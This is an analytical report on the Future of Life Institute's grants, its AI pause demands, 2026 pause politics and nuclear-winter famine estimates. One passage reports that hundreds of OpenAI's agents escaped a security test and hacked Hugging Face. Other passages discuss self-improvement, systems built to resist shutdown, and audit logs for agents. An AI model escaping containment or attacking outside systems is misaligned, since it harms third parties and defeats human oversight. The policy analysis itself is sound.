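The simplest substitute for a breakdown of spending by cause is a count of grants. The Future of Life Institute's *Grantmaking work* page lists 105 grants across nine programs. Ten of these (10%) are in the nuclear war program. Excluding the 44 AI safety grants from the 2015 and 2018 programs, which FLI launched before Buterin's gift, raises that share to 16%. A count gives the same weight to a $15,000 grant as to a $1.5 million grant, and this one omits FLI's fellowships, which are all about AI.

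Dollars are a better measure, but the timing of grants makes them hard to use. On its *Nuclear War Research* page, the Future of Life Institute offered at least $3 million for studies of up to three years and expected most awards to be between $100,000 and $500,000. The ten awards total $4.06 million, and their average of $406,000 is within that range. The projects cover subjects such as smoke, climate, crops and the ozone layer. The largest award may be the $500,000 listed in the institute's *Impacts of Nuclear War on Agriculture and Global Food Security* for the climate scientist Alan Robock and his colleagues at Rutgers University.

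The projects funded by FLI's $4.06 million in nuclear grants could run for three years. Spread evenly over 2023 to 2025, the money makes up about 8% of FLI's spending in each of the first two years and 3% in the last. Counting it all in 2023 would overstate FLI's nuclear funding that year, at 25% of its $16.3 million in spending and 41% of its grants.

The nuclear money may not all have gone through FLI's 2023 accounts. Kindora lists a grant of $619,861 solely for university research on the consequences of nuclear war. Another grant, of $2.47 million, paid for such research and four other projects, including The Elders and the youth group Encode. FLI lists both groups under its 2024 grants, so some of the nuclear money probably went out in 2024. Based on these two entries, the traceable nuclear research money is between $0.6 million and $3.1 million. The 25% is therefore best read as an upper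 estimate for one unusual year.

An organization's list of projects shows what it wants visitors to notice. In August 2026, FLI's site listed 33 projects, and the descriptions of three (9%) mentioned nuclear or biological danger. That count is a little low because it leaves out the Future of Life Award, which honors people who helped to protect humanity. The award's description mentions neither danger, but FLI gave it for nuclear matters in 2017, 2018, 2022 and 2023, and for biological ones in 2019 and 2020. Including the award brings the count to four of 33, or 12%. The list is a poor measure of effort, because an advertising campaign and a single open letter each count as one project.

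The dates of an organization's publications and awards should show whether it is still working on a subject. In September 2026, the newest article on the Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear Weapons* page was from June 2019, about banks that invest in nuclear weapons. The institute later released an open letter against nuclear escalation in Ukraine in October 2022 and the letter with The Elders in February 2024. The latest award on the page, from 2023, went to the makers of two films about nuclear war.

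The 2019 date understates how active the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was, because FLI's labels are unreliable. Its *Biotechnology* page includes an April 2024 article that opens with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false, and an August 2023 article about AI and "new and old weapons of mass destruction". Both belong at least as much on the nuclear page. The biotechnology page also has a July 2024 article about testing AI in languages other than English, which has no obvious place there. Its newest item, from March 2026, is about whether AI will cure cancer.

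Once these labels are corrected, nearly all of FLI's recent articles on nuclear and biological danger are also about AI. The newest post on the biotechnology page that isn't about AI is from December 2019 and concerns gene drives. FLI's publicity may also give these risks less weight than its spending does. The nuclear research grants were made in 2023, but the introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) illustrates that year's grantmaking with AI safety research and a fellowship program. It brings up nuclear risk through *Artificial Escalation*, the film about AI in nuclear command.

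### Where convergence work belongs

Spending on convergence work, which addresses AI's overlap with other risks, is the hardest to classify. FLI's largest known grant of this kind went to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organization that scientists founded in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb. Its announcement, *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024), described an 18-month project on AI and nuclear weapons, biology, military autonomy and cyber security. The project was to include expert workshops, policy fellows and research.

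The project ended in May 2026 with the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026). The main conclusion is that AI risk comes from the interaction between ever more capable tools and the institutions that use them, so no single field contains it. The report borrows a formula from national security:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

If risk is the product of threat, vulnerability and harm, AI may raise all three. It can help attackers do more, it adds opaque systems in which faults can go unnoticed, and it can shorten the time for a response so that failures do more harm. Because the terms multiply, a 20% increase in each would raise the risk by 73%.

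FAS describes three views of AI without predicting how far it will go: that present AI is overhyped, that AI is a powerful but manageable technology, and that AI could become autonomous and stronger than humans. Most of the analysis uses the last two, and the recommendations are meant to work under either. FAS recommends more technical expertise in government, better tests of AI systems, stronger model security, and independent review before anyone uses AI in high-risk settings such as those close to nuclear weapons. It also wants to delay wide access to capabilities that favor attackers, and to build resilience through measures such as public health plans.

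The evidence behind this comes mostly from meetings of specialists, and the formula organizes their judgments without measuring anything. It is still useful to an official deciding what to ask about a new AI system, but much less useful to someone mainly worried about nuclear war or a pandemic.

Work of this kind leaves out the dangers that exist without AI. FLI's own nuclear page lists several, including about 13,000 warheads, missiles on hair-trigger alert, new weapons programs and the famine that would follow a nuclear winter. FAS notes elsewhere that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons has expired, so no treaty caps their strategic arsenals for the first time since 1972. The biological risks left out include natural outbreaks, accidental laboratory leaks, research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and weapons programs that don't use AI. Better public health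 plans would help in many of these cases, but most of the report's other recommendations would not.

FLI's $1.5 million grant to FAS equals about 18% of its 2024 grants, which came to roughly $8.3 million. A funder could count all of it as nuclear and biological work or all of it as AI work. Counting half as nuclear and biological work is also defensible, since three of the project's six briefing topics are in those areas. Kindora's tax filing data lists only $750,000 to FAS, perhaps a first installment.

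One practical test is how much of a project would still make sense if AI did not exist. Robock's study of harvests after a nuclear war would be unaffected, but little of the FAS project would remain, so by this test it belongs with AI. A careful organization would still report convergence work on a separate line and let readers decide. The distinction matters more for a group that campaigns for a pause, because convergence work addresses only the nuclear and biological risk that a pause might itself limit, not the risk that would continue regardless.

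The closing event also focused more on AI than on nuclear risk. Most of the guests worked on AI policy, and the Federation of American Scientists (2026) announced prizes there for AI advocacy, AI work in civil society and industry, and AI policy leadership. Two of the winners lead organizations that FLI also funds, Encode and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company HITRECORD, though there is nothing improper in that.

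### Buterin's complaint

In March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from FLI's current work. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* quotes him as saying that, at the time of his gift, FLI showed him a roadmap for "all major existential risks (bio, nuclear, AI…)", along with efforts to promote peace and help people find out what is true. He said FLI had since turned to large-scale cultural and political advocacy about AI, which he considered a substantially different plan. He had expected FLI to get only $10–25 million for the SHIB, but said it got about $500 million.

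The accounts roughly support his figure. The contributions FLI received in 2021, less that year's losses on sales, come to about $547 million. Further investment losses of $150.8 million in 2022 reduced this to about $396 million, so FLI had much less to give away than the headlines about the gift suggested.

FLI's best defense is that AI now affects all the other risks. Aguirre, its chief executive, made that argument in May 2026 when the FAS project ended, though he was discussing the project, not Buterin. He called AI "a force multiplier reshaping the risk landscape" across nuclear, biological, cyber and military systems. FLI also describes Buterin's gift as unconditional. If so, FLI could change its plans without breaking an agreement, and the complaint is about unmet expectations.

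FLI's statements from the time fit Buterin's description of the roadmap. In its 2022 call for nuclear research, FLI listed its priorities as advanced AI, militarized AI, nuclear war, biological risk, biodiversity and "new pro-social platforms". In January 2023, Tegmark posted an official statement that FLI worked on catastrophic risks, "particularly those from nuclear war and future advanced artificial intelligence".

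By 2025 the balance had shifted toward AI. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* page describes eight grants to institutions, none of them for nuclear or biological work. They include funding for HITRECORD's videos on AI risk, a faith-based initiative in Utah, and a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project. FLI now also runs a national advertising campaign for AI regulation, and it spent more on marketing in 2025 alone than the whole nuclear research program reportedly cost. FLI says it made many other grants that year through open calls, so the list of eight is incomplete, but Buterin's description of cultural and political advocacy is fair.

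The word "pivot" is only partly accurate, because all 44 grants in FLI's 2015 and 2018 programs were for AI safety. FLI's grantmaking was broadest for a short period after Buterin's gift. It has since moved back toward AI safety, with far more money and much more campaigning.

Parts of the roadmap also got more money than Buterin's complaint suggests. Kindora lists three FLI grants worth $8.3 million to the Improve the News Foundation, for tools that help people find the truth and for a better "informational ecosystem". Lightcone gave the same foundation another $8.0 million. These grants total $16.3 million, four times the reported sum for nuclear research, and they fit the part of the roadmap about truth quite well.

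Biological risk seems to have received the least funding. None of the 24 grants on Kindora's FLI list has a stated purpose that mentions pandemics or biosecurity, though the FAS project did cover AI and biology. Two grants for biodiversity conservation total $1.3 million. Some descriptions are too vague to classify, and the missing $185.1 million could change the result. On the available figures, though, Buterin has a stronger case about biology than about nuclear war.

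A donor who wants a certain balance between AI and nuclear or biological work should put it in writing. FLI's 2025 accounts show no donor-restricted funds, so its board can spend all of FLI's money as it thinks best. A restricted gift for nuclear or biological work would at least have to appear separately in the accounts. It might still free other money for AI, so the donor should also ask what FLI would have spent on that work anyway.

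### How CSER compares

For a university research centre like CSER, a breakdown of researchers' time by subject would be more informative than a breakdown of grants. Its output gives a rough idea of how that time is divided. CSER published 24 papers and other works in 2022, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Grants* page, which highlights one on catastrophic climate change and one on huge volcanic eruptions. That year CSER also advised governments and international bodies on pandemic preparedness, the nuclear risks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and AI. Its work seems to be spread much more widely than FLI's, although papers take years to write and a list of highlights can favor work that got the most press.

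According to the same page, FLI money enabled CSER to fund a full five-year post for a director. Matthew Connelly took up the post in July 2023, and S. M. Amadae now holds it. CSER could not have recruited a director of that caliber without FLI's support, according to the page. That is a lot to owe one funder, especially for a centre that advises governments on a technology the funder wants to restrict.

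The grant also shows how a funder's figures can understate its help for smaller causes. A director works on all of a centre's subjects, so FLI partly funded research on pandemics, nuclear war and volcanoes, which a list of grants by subject would not show. The fairest way to count such a grant is to divide it among subjects in proportion to the time the centre's researchers spend on each. CSER would need to publish those figures, and it has good reason to, since they would also help show that it still sets its own agenda. The centre's account of its mission and work does not call for an AI pause, so FLI's money does not appear to have led CSER to support FLI's main demand.

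## Asking for an AI pause

To be usable, a demand for an AI pause has to specify what must stop, who must stop it, what triggers the pause, how anyone can check compliance, and what ends it. Otherwise, a laboratory that agrees to pause won't know which work to stop, and a government that wants to enforce the pause won't know whom to inspect. Campaigners often neglect to say what would end the pause. People who want a six-month pause and people who want a fifty-year one can sign the same text if it has no end date or condition, but they will come into conflict as soon as the demand is met.

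An open letter doesn't need all of these points, because it is meant to gather signatures and each added detail drives some signers away. The grades below measure how much work remained for anyone who wanted to turn each of FLI's texts into law, so a letter with weak grades may still have been good publicity.

### FLI's demands since 2023

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked all AI labs to immediately pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It was unclear which systems this covered, because there was no agreed measure of a system's power. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), published nine days later, suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some amount of computation, but did not give a number. FLI wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" but didn't explain how to achieve this. Labs and outside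 experts were supposed to use the time to write protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI didn't explain whether training could resume if they failed.

The letter has 31,810 signatures, according to *FLI Open Letters* from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, reported more than 30,000 signers on 31 March, but FLI's 5 May copy of the letter gives 27,565. FLI probably removed false names in between, since it admitted that people had maliciously added some before the launch. Petitions with famous signers should have checks in place before the text can leak.

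The Future of Life Institute (FLI) later conceded that the labs had ignored its letter, writing in *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026) that its call "was not heeded."

FLI's next big demand was a ban on developing superintelligence, made in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the statement's launch to 22 October 2025. The ban would end only with "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and with strong public support. FLI defines superintelligence by what it could do, so a laboratory could endorse the ban and keep training larger models until somebody decided that the next one would be superintelligent. The statement has no addressee, start date or method of inspection. The terms for ending the ban are better than those in the 2023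 letter because they depend on safety instead of a fixed period, though FLI named nobody to judge whether the two conditions are met.

The statement's lack of detail probably helped it attract signers. The first signers included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the former Irish president Mary Robinson, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's AI page lists 134,015 signatures as of autumn 2026. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cites both this statement and the 2023 letter. The bill would stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passes a safety law.

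The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced it on 4 March, the same month Buterin publicly broke with FLI. The declaration has 33 principles, and signers agree only with their "spirit". One principle repeats the ban on superintelligence with the same two conditions. Another rules out systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. A third is close to a working procedure. It requires independent review before the development of highly autonomous systems that people could not obviously control, and reviewers must have the power to prohibit them. Most of the other principles are about children, families, jobs, privacy and legal liability.

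This breadth brought in organizations that had never campaigned for a pause. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* opens with the logos of 42 endorsers, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, PauseAI and ControlAI. None of the 42 is known mainly for work on nuclear weapons or pandemics. The Future of Life Institute also polled 1,004 likely US voters in February 2026 and found that more than eight in ten wanted human oversight of AI and accountability for harm. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. An advocacy group that writes both statements can easily make one unattractive, so I consider the poll weak evidence of support for a halt.

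In September 2026 FLI turned to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to halt it. He also wanted countries to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, FLI policy director Brakel (2026) asked countries to press companies to "limit" self-improvement "until the research to make it safe has been done". Brakel also wanted investment in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China.

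For a company that already uses AI for much of its research, a literal "halt" would stop that work at once, while a "limit" might not affect it. Anthropic, for example, reported in the filing for its stock market launch that its model Claude writes over 90% of its own code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

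That month FLI also signed a more precise text, the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) by CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect. Its signers want governments to turn the limits that companies now set for themselves into a common threshold, verified by independent bodies. An authority would require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe, including those used only by their own staff, because self-improvement happens inside a laboratory before any release. The signers left the threshold to negotiation. One possible rule would cap the share of a laboratory's computing power that AI agents may use for research without human approval, and let auditors read the logs.

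| Demand | What stops | Who must stop | Trigger | Check | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 letter | Partial: training beyond GPT-4, with no measure of power | Clear: all AI labs | Clear: immediately | Missing: "verifiable", but no method | Partial: six months or more, no condition for resuming |
| October 2025 statement | Partial: superintelligence, defined by its abilities | Missing | Missing | Missing | Partial: two conditions, no judge |
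| March 2026 declaration | Partial: superintelligence and some risky designs | Partial: AI companies in general | Partial: review when control is in doubt | Partial: independent overseers, no procedure | Partial: two conditions, for superintelligence only |
| September 2026 statements | Partial: self-improvement, with no threshold yet | Clear: AI companies, under national laws | Clear: immediately | Partial: licenses and auditors now, hardware later | Partial: when research makes it safe, no judge |

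The September statements are the most usable of the four. The October 2025 statement has by far the most signatures but is the least usable.

### Pause politics in late 2026

AI companies began to talk about slowing down in the summer of 2026. ABC7's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (2026) described Anthropic as calling for a global freeze, but FLI said only that the company had urged others to consider a slowdown or pause. In July, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders signed the appeal "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026).

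Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September. *'Hit the Brakes'* (Conley, 2026) summarizes his three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit outside evaluators. Amodei's plan is strong on checking, where FLI's demands have been weak, but it has no figure for the permitted rate of progress.

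FLI deserves only limited credit for this change. Amodei's stated reasons were that AI was speeding up AI development and that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped a security test and hacked the startup Hugging Face. Years of campaigning may have made a slowdown easier to propose, but the events of 2026 seem to have mattered more.

Sanders replied to Amodei that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the gas. He and Representative Greg Casar had announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the ban would be permanent, and a separate pause on advanced AI would last until a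 federal regulator had set safety rules. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

The bill is better than any FLI text on who must stop and what ends the pause, but its definition of superintelligence is a problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. FLI's definition requires AI to beat all humans by a wide margin at nearly everything. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president thought might qualify as artificial general intelligence, so a court might well find that the permanent ban covered a product already on sale. Ending that ban would also require a new law, whereas FLI's prohibition could end once its two conditions were met.

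Congress had not passed the bill by early December. *Reason* magazine reported in November that Casar was calling a narrower ban on self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. This would bring him closer to FLI's September demand. A competing bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would only have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for AI agents, according to Common Dreams.

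Abroad, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in September that AI must stay under human control, and the UN secretary-general asked for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Earlier that month, he had told a reporter that "It's going to be fine" and that he worried most about falling behind China. By late 2026, many influential people wanted AI to advance more slowly, but few governments had come close to endorsing a halt.

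### Nuclear and biological arguments in the campaign

FLI has used nuclear and biological history to argue that people can hold back a dangerous technology. A footnote to the 2023 letter lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous) as things that society has paused. In its answers to questions about the letter, FLI added the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Asilomar is a good precedent for a short pause among a few laboratories but a poor one for a moratorium of 15 years or more, because the biologists resumed work fairly quickly and had no investors waiting for a return.

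The newsletter announcing the letter also mentioned the Manhattan Project scientists who urged the United States in 1945 not to use the atomic bomb on Japan. They failed, so their example is a better argument that a warning is urgent than that it will succeed.

The Future of Life Award has a similar purpose. FLI gave it in 2017 to Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis, and in 2018 to Stanislav Petrov. Matthew Meselson received it in 2019 for his work against biological weapons, and William Foege and Viktor Zhdanov received it in 2020 for helping to eradicate smallpox. The 2024 award went to three pioneers of computer ethics and AI safety. Arkhipov and Petrov are good examples for a campaign about restraint, but each made a single decision in a crisis. The smallpox campaign is closer to what a pause would need, since the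 United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on it for years despite being rivals.

FLI combined the causes most directly in its 2024 letter with The Elders on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. FLI's summary of the letter does not mention a pause. Far fewer people signed the letter than signed FLI's letters on AI alone.

| FLI open letter | Subject | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | AI | 134,015 |
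| Autonomous weapons | AI in weapons | 34,378 |
| Pause Giant AI Experiments | AI | 31,810 |
| UN ban on nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons | 3,789 |
| Letter with The Elders | Four threats | 2,672 |
| Nuclear escalation in Ukraine | Nuclear war | 998 |

Signature counts depend heavily on publicity, and a letter to heads of government may not need many signatures, so what The Elders did next is a better test. They wrote in their own statement that "AI is here to stay" and asked for inclusive, accountable governance, which is quite different from FLI's position. Individual members have gone further than the group. Mary Robinson, a former chair, signed the superintelligence statement, and two others signed a call in Rome for a slowdown. The Elders and FLI also cosponsored a forum in New York in September 2026, where ministers asked for treaty talks on autonomous weapons. FLI therefore gained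 a partner on weapons and a few prominent supporters on superintelligence, but The Elders as a group did not adopt its main demand.

### The Rome assembly

More than 200 people met at the Pope's summer residence near Rome from 14 to 16 July 2026 to discuss AI and nuclear war. Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) names International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) and the Nobel Laureates Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War as the initiators. Pugwash, a scientists' group that has long worked on disarmament, describes itself as an organizing partner in *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026). The guests included experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The nuclear movement was taking up AI, whereas FLI had started with AI and moved to nuclear weapons.

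Diaz-Maurin's *AI for peace* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed the resulting Rome Declaration. Juan Manuel Santos and Denis Mukwege of The Elders, who took part in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, also signed. The declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), asks governments and companies to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" through verification and evaluations. It also opposes fully automated self-improvement "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems".

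Both passages are weaker than FLI's demands. Enabling a slowdown means building the tools for one, which is similar to what the AI developers proposed two weeks later. A company could also continue automated self-improvement if it considered its monitoring and off switch adequate. The nuclear demands are firmer. The signers want a treaty against the reckless use of AI in nuclear command and launch systems, longer decision times for leaders, lower alert levels, and negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons within an agreed period.

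The passage on a slowdown also got little attention afterwards. The Peace and Health Blog's headline was about abolishing nuclear weapons and mentioned AI as an added risk. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) put slowing AI in the headline but opened with the treaty on nuclear command and did not quote the passage. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (Dumont, 2026) reported that the speakers agreed AI should not be feared, though most wanted safeguards urgently. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, called the declaration "a useful starting point" whose value depends on governments turning it into rules.

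The joint message gained allies but made the demand less clear. The Rome text won support for slowing AI from respected disarmament groups, which a pause campaigner could hardly have done alone, but nobody could enforce its AI passages as written. A multi-cause organization can use such a text to gain a hearing and then present a separate, stricter demand on AI. For that reason, FLI's decision to limit its superintelligence statement to AI looks sensible.

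### The university route

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) appears never to have called for an AI pause as an institution. Cambridge's account of the centre's influence on policy doesn't mention one, and CSER was not among the 22 organizations listed under the September 2026 statement on self-improvement, which the Existential Risk Observatory and FLI signed.

People at CSER have supported a pause in their own names. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh signed the 2023 letter, which lists him as the centre's executive director. Other signers included Shahar Avin, a senior researcher; José Hernández-Orallo, a professor with a CSER affiliation; and the co-founders Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn. Rachel Bronson, then president of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also signed. A job title on a petition identifies the signer and doesn't commit the employer, but readers can easily miss the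 difference. A centre that wants to stay neutral should have a written rule about how staff use their titles when signing petitions.

The signatures are limited evidence of what these researchers think. FLI staff wrote the letter after consulting a few experts, the other signers saw it only when asked to sign, and FLI acknowledged that some didn't fully agree with it. Avin's research supports a narrower restraint. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report on which he was a leading author, suggested that researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it and consider sharing it less openly. That would slow the spread of dangerous methods without stopping anyone from developing them.

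The University of Cambridge credits CSER with changing international norms on the publication of AI research and on risk assessment, creating a parliamentary group on future generations, and inspiring a campaign for a Future Generations Bill in Britain. Universities write such accounts to show their research in a good light. A parliamentary group can keep legislators interested in a subject but can't make law, and a campaign for a bill may fail. The change in publication norms is the most relevant to AI restraint, but it is also the hardest to trace to one centre, because AI companies had commercial reasons to publish less.

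CSER's neutrality probably helps it advise governments that would not invite a campaigner. It could fill the gaps in FLI's demands without endorsing them. For instance, FLI's prohibition depends on a "broad scientific consensus" that nobody has defined. CSER's method for questioning experts could make this measurable, for example as the share of a panel, fixed in advance, that considers a given system controllable.

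### Objections to a pause

Many critics argue that nobody could enforce a pause. The developers' appeal in July supports them, since its signers build these systems and believe that the tools for pacing progress don't exist yet. FLI replied in 2023 that only a very small number of companies could train such models, and that computation is a fair proxy for a model's power. That proxy works reasonably well for large training runs but less well for self-improvement, where AI may find better methods that run on the same chips. Evaluators inside the laboratories could watch for this, and Amodei and Altman have both accepted the idea. A pause among a few American companies therefore looks enforceable if the government wants one, but a pause that includes China needs verification that both sides trust. Brakel's request for investment in hardware is an admission that such verification isn't ready.

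Another objection is that a pause would concentrate power in the companies already ahead. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), accused Anthropic of keeping its best model for its own frontier research while restricting others. He argued that anyone serious about slowing self-improvement would instead bar the leading laboratory from using its top model for such research and give everyone else access. Howard opposes a slowdown and would rather open the technology up. His complaint is a good argument against voluntary restraint designed by the leading company, but a much weaker one against a halt that applies to that company first.

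FLI's reply to this objection is hard to reconcile with its reply to another. In 2023 it assured critics that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. A pause too short for rivals to catch up preserves the leaders' advantage, while a longer one spreads power more widely but gives the leading country a reason to refuse. A 15-year moratorium would be long enough for rivals to catch up, so it would have to bind them too. It would also give great power to whoever inspects the laboratories. The Pro-Human Declaration's principles against monopolies and industry influence over regulators address the companies' power, but FLI has written less about how to limit the inspectors' power.

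Critics also warn of a backlash. Trump has refused to join an international scheme, so the campaign has not persuaded the person whose consent it most needs. But his refusal is weak evidence that campaigning hardened his position, because he was already worried about China. The superintelligence statement has so far been difficult to dismiss as one party's project because its supporters range from Bannon to Rice.

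The greater danger may be to relations with the companies. In June 2026 Aguirre welcomed Anthropic's warning and offered to work "with anyone who agrees". In November he and Max Tegmark signed a public statement against the company, and Tegmark called it "the most guilty" of the AI companies on self-improvement. FLI had grounds for the attack, since by its account Anthropic had dropped promises to pause unsafe development and was presenting self-improvement to investors as a competitive advantage. But Amodei had also offered outside evaluators more access than FLI had specified in any of its demands, and condemning a company that makes such an offer gives other companies less reason to match it. FLI could reduce that risk by publishing the exact commitments that would lead it to withdraw its criticism.

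## Running nuclear-risk work alongside

FLI's nuclear work is very different from its AI campaign. FLI has published open letters against nuclear weapons, but most of its known nuclear funding has gone to scientists who study nuclear winter and its effects. Whether that was a good choice depends on how much a few million dollars of research can reduce uncertainty about nuclear winter, and on whether governments would act differently as a result.

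### How a nuclear winter would happen

The heat from a warhead exploding over a city ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast wave wrecks buildings, which starts more fires in the rubble. Where enough fuel lies close together, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, follows the consequences from there to the food supply.

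The height of the soot matters as much as the amount. Soot in the lowest layer of the atmosphere settles or rains out within days or weeks. The National Academies explain that in the stratosphere, the layer above, it can last for years and spread much farther. It lasts because it is above the rain and because the air there gets warmer with height, so it hardly mixes vertically. The soot also absorbs sunlight, which heats the air around it and makes it rise further.

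Smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 and Australian wildfires in 2019 and 2020 rose in this way and circled the world for months. Those fires produced at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, though, while the smallest war in the best-known famine study puts 5 million tonnes into the stratosphere. The wildfires are good evidence that soot can lift itself, but not that burning cities would send up that much.

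With less sunlight, the land cools quickly, the oceans cool more slowly, and rainfall drops. Crops ripen too late or die of cold, and people starve once they have eaten the stored food, especially if other countries stop exporting food.

The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is the product of three numbers:

soot in the stratosphere = fuel burned × soot per tonne of fuel × share that gets that high

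*Nuclear War In a World Brimming With Plastic* (Yook and Solomon, 2025) assumes that a war between India and Pakistan would burn 250 million tonnes of fuel and that 2% of it would become soot, which makes 5 million tonnes. Scientists disagree about all three numbers.

### The estimates of two and five billion deaths

The best-known famine estimate comes from a 2022 study by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues. They used a climate model to calculate how six different amounts of soot would change temperature, rain and sunlight. They then fed those changes into a crop model and a fishery model, and converted the results into calories for each country.

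Estimating deaths from calorie supplies required guessing how people would react. The figures below assume that all international food trade stops and that people eat half of the grain that now feeds livestock. They also assume that each country keeps as many people alive as it can on 1,911 calories per person a day, and that everyone else starves by the end of the second year. The study uses 2010 populations, which total about 6.7 billion in the countries covered.

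| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
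| India–Pakistan | 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies–Russia | 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Calories from the main crops fall by 7% over the first five years in the smallest war, by up to 50% with 47 million tonnes of soot, and by about 90% in the worst years after the largest war.

The headline figure of more than 2 billion deaths after an India–Pakistan war comes from the two largest of the five versions of that war. Both involve at least 250 warheads, each nearly seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The National Academies suggest a baseline of 150 warheads for a regional war and 2,000 for a war between major powers, less than half the number in the famine study. They also think a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. The 2 billion and 5 billion figures are best read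 as estimates for very severe wars.

The assumption about trade matters just as much. If the world shared its food evenly, everyone would have enough after the smallest war. With 27 million tonnes of soot, everyone could survive if households also wasted nothing. Even with 47 million tonnes, there would be enough for all if people also ate all the crops now grown for animals. Perfect sharing won't happen, but the comparison suggests that keeping some trade open could save more people than any new crop, at least after a regional war.

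The study may also be too optimistic in places, because it leaves out radioactive contamination and shortages of fuel and fertilizer. But farmers might switch to hardier crops, which would reduce the toll.

### How much soot, and how high?

The main dissent comes from Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. In 2018 they simulated a nuclear explosion and its fire in fine detail and put the resulting smoke into a global climate model. They predicted less soot, less spread and therefore milder effects than Robock's group did, according to the review *Extinction of the human species*.

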